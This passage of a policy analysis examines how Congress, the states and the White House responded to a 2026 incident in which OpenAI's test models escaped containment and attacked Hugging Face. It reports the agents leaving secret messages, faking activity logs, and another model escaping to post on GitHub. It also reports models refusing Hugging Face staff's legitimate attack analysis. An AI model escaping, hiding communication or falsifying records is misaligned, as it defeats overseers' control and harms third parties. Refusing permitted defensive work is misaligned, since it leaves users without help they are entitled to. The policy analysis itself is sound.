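Congress was also considering new requirements for AI developers. By June Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a bill on mandatory testing, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. He later cited the breach as "precisely why we need secure testing", according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The June draft of the Great American AI Act already called for twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections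 for Three Years* (2026).

The breach can explain very little of the text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent audits. Reuters noted that six House members proposed it "days after" OpenAI's announcement, but two of its sponsors had published the June draft seven weeks earlier.

The breach's effect on the Kill Switch Act is harder to judge. Its sponsors had a bill ready within two days, which suggests they had started work before the disclosure. The idea was at least two years old, having appeared in California's vetoed SB 1047. The breach probably determined when the bill came out and how much attention it got. Kingdon expected accidents to work this way, by giving existing proposals a chance to advance.

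### What changed after July

The table gives a rough judgement of how much the breach contributed to each response.

| Response | What existed before 21 July | Likely role of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to OpenAI and Meta | Nothing on these accidents | Direct cause |
| State investigations and lawsuits over the breach | Nothing on these accidents | Direct cause |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The idea, and probably some of the text | Timing and publicity |
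| FRONTIER Act of 23 July | The June draft | Publicity at most |
| Hawley's investigation and hearing | Hawley already wanted mandatory federal testing | Main cause, with some help from Coxon's resignation |
| Bills in November and December with power to block models | Warner's and Gottheimer's testing proposals | Probably made stronger powers easier to propose |
| Proposals to let states keep stricter laws | Democratic objections to preemption | Small compared with the midterms |

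The breach's direct effects are mostly inquiries. The public knows more about what OpenAI did because of the letters, the hearing and the lawsuits, but none of these sets a rule for future tests.

Many of the politicians who responded most strongly already wanted regulation. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in September 2025 to make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation. Casar had already been vocal in supporting AI regulation. An accident that energises existing supporters helps them, but it changes the chance of a law less than an accident that converts opponents.

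There is less evidence that the breach changed senators' minds. At the September hearing, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, still worried that slowing down would help China, which was one of the arguments for the 2025 moratorium. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate freely.

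The bills did become stronger after the breach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two that appeared in the week before 4 December as the most comprehensive to date. The liability rule in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, fits the Hugging Face case closely. Hawley had argued for the same principle in September: "if you break it, you pay for it." It is reasonable to credit the breach with some of the change. But the administration was already holding back particular models in June, and the other bill, the MONITOR Act, would in effect write that practice into law.

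The election probably explains the change on preemption better than the breach does. The July bill would have displaced fewer state laws than the June draft, but its sponsors could hardly have rewritten it in the two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A Senate draft in September and Anthropic's draft in October would still have overridden state laws, although everyone involved knew about the breach by then. The leading proposals dropped preemption only after Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

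House Democrats had rejected the June draft within hours of its release, Tech Times reported. They opposed preemption without needing an accident to persuade them, and the midterms gave them the power to act. But the election can't fully explain the general retreat from preemption, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had no obvious electoral reason to accept stricter state laws. The breach may have contributed by making it more embarrassing to ask for relief from state safety rules.

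Polls are a poor guide to the breach's effect on public opinion because Americans were worried about AI long before it. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. To isolate the breach's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after 21 July. Even then, the result would also include the effect of Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures.

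### Was it a focusing event?

The breach meets most of Birkland's conditions. It seemed sudden to the public, it was the first of its kind, and a worse version is easy to imagine. Officials and the public learned of OpenAI's role on the same day, though OpenAI had known for two or three days.

Within three weeks, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar accidents, so the breach was no longer rare. This need not weaken its effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune that the breach might not prompt regulation in isolation, but that US regulators had now had several wake-up moments, including Mythos. The research on floods also suggests that an event need not be rare to have an effect.

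The condition about a community that suffers the harm fits least well. Hugging Face, the main victim, did not campaign for regulation. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called the attack "quite mind-blowing". His main complaint was that safeguards were too strict. When his staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the models refused because the work looked too much like hacking, so the staff used a Chinese model instead.

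In the chatbot cases, bereaved parents testified for new laws. After the breach, the campaigners were groups that already worried about loss of control, including the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both endorsed the Kill Switch Act. These groups resemble the scientists in Birkland's comparison, who had a programme ready for each new earthquake. They could explain the breach to legislators quickly, but they could not speak as its victims.

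People also drew opposite lessons from the breach. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued that the United States should support open models, which anyone can download and run, so that defenders would not depend on Chinese ones. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models. Birkland found similar disagreement over the lessons of nuclear accidents.

The shutdown power in the Kill Switch Act probably would not have prevented or limited the accident. Hugging Face stopped the attack by 13 July, five or six days before OpenAI found evidence of the escape. Federal officials could not have ordered the shutdown of an attack that the developer had not noticed. The act's reporting duty would have been more useful afterwards, especially if the breach fell below the three states' reporting thresholds, as Covino and colleagues think it probably did.

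OpenAI could have stopped its models earlier, on 27 June and 5 July, when its security systems raised alarms but the tests continued. A rule requiring staff to halt a test after such an alarm, or an auditor checking whether they did, might well have prevented the attack. This is clearer in hindsight, and a large company's security systems produce many false alarms. Still, the episode suggests that rules about how developers run their own tests would have helped more than a power to switch models off.

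### Did the warning shot work?

Researchers had debated for years whether governments would act after a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to alarm people but short of a catastrophe. Kahn and Forlini report that some security experts had expected nothing to change until a "Three Mile Island for AI".

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that even this would be enough. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, "Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much", he noted that governments had still not banned gain-of-function research after COVID-19, an enormous warning about dangerous viruses. Such research can involve making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He saw little reason to expect a better response to AI.

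Others have concluded from similar history that advocates should prepare proposals before a crisis. They often cite the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1982 that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". On this view, whether a warning shot works depends partly on which proposals are ready when it comes.

So far the second group has the stronger argument about process, since the politicians who moved fastest (Lieu, Moran, Warner and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act) all had something prepared. But Soares has the stronger argument about results, since more than four months later no new federal statute applied to the kind of test that went wrong.

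Four months is a short time, however. Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and more than two years to pass the Federal Aviation Act after the Grand Canyon collision. Soares's example, the response to COVID-19, also now looks very slow rather than absent, because President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. A fair judgment of the breach's effects would have to wait at least until the new Congress has had a session.

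Another reason for the slow response may be that in July 2026 no federal agency could set binding rules for how OpenAI tested its models. Anyone who wanted such a rule had to persuade Congress first. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could tighten its own rules, as the FDA did after the Tylenol poisonings.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If developers comply, the breach may change their practices before it changes any statute.

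### Did hype lead regulators to the wrong fixes?

Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, the law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, objected to how both OpenAI and its critics were telling the story. In her view, OpenAI had described its failure to contain its models as proof of their capability, so the apology also served as an advertisement shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Klonick does not claim that OpenAI staged the breach. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products and so helps to promote them.

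Klonick argues that people who see the problem as a machine too powerful to contain will ask for a kill switch. But she says the breach revealed a company that had disabled safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed an outsider to harm, with no duty to disclose anything beforehand and no clear liability afterwards. For those problems, she prefers compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, liability to third parties, and security standards for internal tests. She also argues that the choice of regulation is hard to undo, and compares it to the cookie notices on websites, which survive although almost everyone agrees that they do little good.

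Bonta takes a similar view in his lawsuit. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This framing also helps his case, because he has to prove that the company was at fault.

Those who saw the breach as a warning about the models themselves have a serious reply. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, stressed that no human directed or intended the attack. He told senators that models are improving faster than the tools to monitor them, and that some already knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. If he is right, better containment is necessary but won't be enough for long, because a later model may escape even a well-built environment. Apollo would gain from rules that require more testing,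 but METR, a nonprofit, described much of the same behaviour.

The August findings support parts of both accounts. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done, which lax security alone does not explain. But OpenAI's alarms had gone off twice, and its staff let the tests continue. A company can be careless with a system that is also unusually hard to control, which makes the carelessness more dangerous.

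Klonick's claim about OpenAI's publicity has held up less well. By 7 August, Forlini (2026) was reporting in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the breach was costing the company millions. OpenAI has since faced lawsuits, a Senate investigation and questions from at least 15 states.

Her prediction about the wrong fixes has not come true so far either. The Kill Switch Act got the early headlines, but it would also require incident reports. The three leading bills in December rely on model evaluations, and one adds liability. These measures are closer to what she asked for, although the bills would also let the government block a model. That power makes more sense for unreleased models than for an attack already in progress. It matters more whether any of the bills would cover developers' internal tests, where this accident began, than whether its sponsors talk about rogue AI.

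## What have these responses done for oversight of frontier AI?

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only state with a frontier AI law in force. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. California makes developers report their most serious accidents, but the state office that receives the reports concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report this one.

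### Did the breach count as a critical safety incident?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the term in the same words, as does Illinois's SB 315, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). California uses a slightly broader definition only in its whistleblower rules, where a theft of model weights that damages property can count even if nobody is injured.

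To be reportable, an event has to fit one of four categories.

| Category | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
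| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

People dispute several points about whether the breach fits the last category, because it would have to meet every condition. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish their task. The evidence of deception is stronger now. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

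The exception for evaluations is also open to interpretation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer.

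The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. The statute lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one way a catastrophe could happen, but the breach exposed some datasets and credentials, which is far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement, as Mission Local reports them, specifies which condition the breach did not meet. Snow spoke before the findings about faked logs came out, so at least the deception condition is worth re-examining.

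The state would have learned little from a report anyway. A report has to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public gets only a yearly summary without company names, starting in January 2027. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, so the 15-day deadline would have fallen in early August, well after the company publicly disclosed the escape on 21 July.

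New York's shorter deadline can also start running earlier, once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Under that rule, a state lawyer might argue that the deadline started running with one of the security alarms that OpenAI's staff didn't act on.

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the definition is circular. Whether a model deceived its developer, or showed a greater risk of catastrophe, is often clear only after an investigation. A developer that hasn't investigated can say it has nothing to report, although the purpose of a report is to give officials a reason to investigate.

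The public learned much more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than it would have from a state report, but OpenAI set the terms of the disclosure. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

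On 3 August, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face called for a rule requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he signed it.

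OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen their own security throughout a model's development.

The proposed rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and it wouldn't require anyone to be injured first, but it is still narrow. KQED notes that a day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, it disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rule might not cover that escape if the post exposed nobody's confidential information, even though the escape was also a failure of containment.

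OpenAI calls its wider strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections while Congress debates, and these protections eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request but wrote that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". He has a point, since states have often legislated before Congress. The word "compatible" matters because a developer that has accepted California's law gains if other states copy it instead of writing their own.

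No amendment appears to have passed. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended, and on 9 September Mission Local still described the change as something the company wanted.

A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a yearly review, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but the review has to cover only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the breach.

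New York may find it easier to adapt. Its new office can make rules and can recommend changes to any part of the law in yearly reports from 2028, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's early choices in carrying out its law will still matter elsewhere.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That is plausible, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection. The bill's required annual audits would probably have mattered more than its definition of an incident, since an auditor might have asked why tests continued after an alarm.

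### The enforcement record

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The first public complaint under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

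OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. Calvin didn't find the wording ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

The dispute shows that any law holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 requires little, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it, as long as it follows the current version and doesn't lie about it.

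The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries could be the most useful part of the law for an accident like the breach, but outsiders can't tell whether companies send them or whether anyone acts on them.

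California's attorney general has had more visible results with older laws. None of the reported claims in the November suit against OpenAI depends on whether SB 53 required the breach to be reported.

### What Order 14409 did

While the states wrote rules about disclosure, the White House began to influence when companies could release their models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed security officials. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), Section 3 requires national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and then to design a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review.

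A participating developer gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, adds that companies and officials would choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A new clearinghouse would help organisations such as power companies and hospitals find and fix weaknesses.

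Companies soon had reason to doubt that the review was voluntary. On 12 June, Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable for about two weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

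Three days after that clearance, GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for its test and was using a more capable unreleased model as well, so the attack doesn't prove that the government's review was careless. But a review before release comes too late to prevent an accident during internal testing.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. Without that information, they can't judge whether the framework would make another breach less likely.

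### The September accord and its deadlines

Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

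| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

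The summer's accidents seem to have influenced these terms. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", wording that fits the breach quite well.

If the companies keep their promises, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement starts. But Stan reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, whereas Illinois will require a published audit report every year. Hiring an auditor is easy to verify, but it matters more whether the auditor can examine internal tests and publish its findings.

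The task force is also working on longer-term policy. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, shortly after the new Congress begins.

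### Is this licensing?

Critics across the political spectrum say the government now has a de facto licensing system, in which officials decide what requirements a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues this, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours technological progress. Companies can refuse in theory, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

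The administration's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials also present the task force as a way to keep the country ahead. Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the president wanted to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence", according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) gives another of the task force's stated aims in its title.

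The disclaimer is a weak defence, because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and didn't need the order's authority. "Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June and early July. The evidence that it became a lasting system is more limited, since it comes mostly from two developers over about a month. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI cooperated at the time but objected to making such government access the "long-term default".

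The arrangement is worse than ordinary licensing in one respect, because a licence applicant usually knows the criteria and can appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, because an official could otherwise use a secret process to punish one company or favour another. This worry is plausible, since the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over defence contracts.

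The order could still be useful if Congress wanted a formal system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's benchmark provides a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory regime would need. The benchmark would help with cyberattacks, but it doesn't measure whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

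### Do the arguments about state power hold up?

Supporters of preemption say that differing state rules burden developers. Lawyers disagree about how much the three frontier laws differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized". For incident reports, the second description is more accurate. The definition is the same in each state, and a developer can meet the usual deadlines by filing within 72 hours, though it has to file with different offices. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI's request for a stricter California law also suggests that the burden is tolerable, at least for a large company.

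The burden on developers could grow as states fix their laws. If California adopted OpenAI's definition and New York wrote a broader one, a developer would have to check each accident against both or report everything the broader one covered.

The claim that states lack technical staff has better support. Arnold and Llerena want more reporting, but they concede that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security risks. States have found some ways around this. New York will charge large developers for the running costs of its new office, and Illinois will rely on private auditors. Reading an accident report also takes less expertise than testing a model.

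California's conclusion in August came from a narrow definition, so more staff wouldn't have changed it. A shortage of experts is a good reason for states to share what they learn with federal agencies. California's law allows this for incident reports. But Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws, such as Illinois's, restrict sharing of companies' internal risk assessments. Congress could offer states technical help without preempting their laws.

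Opponents of a federal ceiling warn that Congress could leave a gap in oversight by displacing state rules without adding federal duties. This was a real possibility in March 2026. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* noted that the White House's legislative framework would preempt state laws but didn't mention safety evaluations of frontier models.

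California's law protects whistleblowers, makes published safety plans enforceable and gives the state regular risk summaries. Although the state laws caught nothing in July, California would lose all of these if it could no longer enforce its law, along with the chance to fix the definition. The September accord does not replace them, because a company can break its promises without penalty.

A rule written after an accident may fit only that accident. OpenAI's proposed amendment, for example, covers break-ins that threaten another organisation's confidential information, but it would not cover a model that unexpectedly helped a tester design a dangerous virus. Legislators who act early can also guess wrong. California wrote its definition before any accident of this kind, and the definition did not cover the first one.

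Arnold and Llerena suggest a broader trigger for reporting. Developers would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that exposed failures of safety or security. An agency could adjust the list as people learned more. A trigger this broad might overwhelm officials with trivial reports, so they would let companies combine less urgent ones into periodic filings and send only a short notice while still containing an accident. This seems better than adding each new kind of accident to the statute after it happens.

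Defenders of state power also argue that several regulators will catch more dangerous events than one would, but this depends on how independent the regulators are. If three regulators work independently and each has a 50% chance of catching an event, the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5%. If all three apply the same definition in the same way, the chance stays at 50%. California, New York and Illinois are closer to the second case for incident reports. Their laws are similar, which makes them cheap to follow but also means the three states would miss the same accidents.

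The case for having several regulators is stronger for investigations, because attorneys general can use different laws and don't have to agree. But the state investigations did not speed up the response to the breach, because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack.

### A second breach under four legal regimes

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer is testing its models' hacking skills. Some of the models escape, break into another company and copy its customer records. The attack causes $5 million in damage but no injuries, and the models don't hide what they are doing. By then the New York and Illinois laws are in force, but Illinois's audit requirement is not.

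In the moratorium scenario, Congress passes the House's 2025 text, which would block AI-specific state laws but keep general ones. In the floor and ceiling scenarios, Congress passes a hypothetical law that requires developers to report any break-in by their models within 72 hours and lets a federal agency suspend the test. The ceiling also bars state frontier AI laws but keeps general ones.

| | State laws alone | Moratorium | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
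|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report the attack under AI law? | No | No | Yes, to the federal agency | Yes, to the federal agency |
| Who can stop the test? | A court, if someone sues | A court, if someone sues | The federal agency or a court | The federal agency or a court |
| Can states enforce the developer's published safety plan? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Can states sue under general laws? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
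| Can California require more after the attack? | Yes | It could pass a law but not enforce it | Yes | No |

Under state laws alone, the attack fits none of the four categories, because nobody is hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion and the models deceive nobody. California could still ask whether the developer had followed its own plan for managing the risks of internal use. The moratorium would remove that option, and officials would receive no report under either regime. The White House could put pressure on the developer under any of the four regimes, as it did with Anthropic, and an auditor might find the problem if the developer had kept its promise to hire one.

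In this example, the floor and the ceiling do equally well at getting the attack reported and stopped. The ceiling saves the developer some paperwork, though perhaps not much, because California and New York may accept a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer that used this option in New York would only have to send the state a copy of its federal report.

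If Congress copied California's definition of a critical safety incident into the federal law, the developer would have no duty to report the attack under either the floor or the ceiling. California could amend its own definition in its next session under the floor, but under the ceiling it would have to wait for Congress to fix the federal one.
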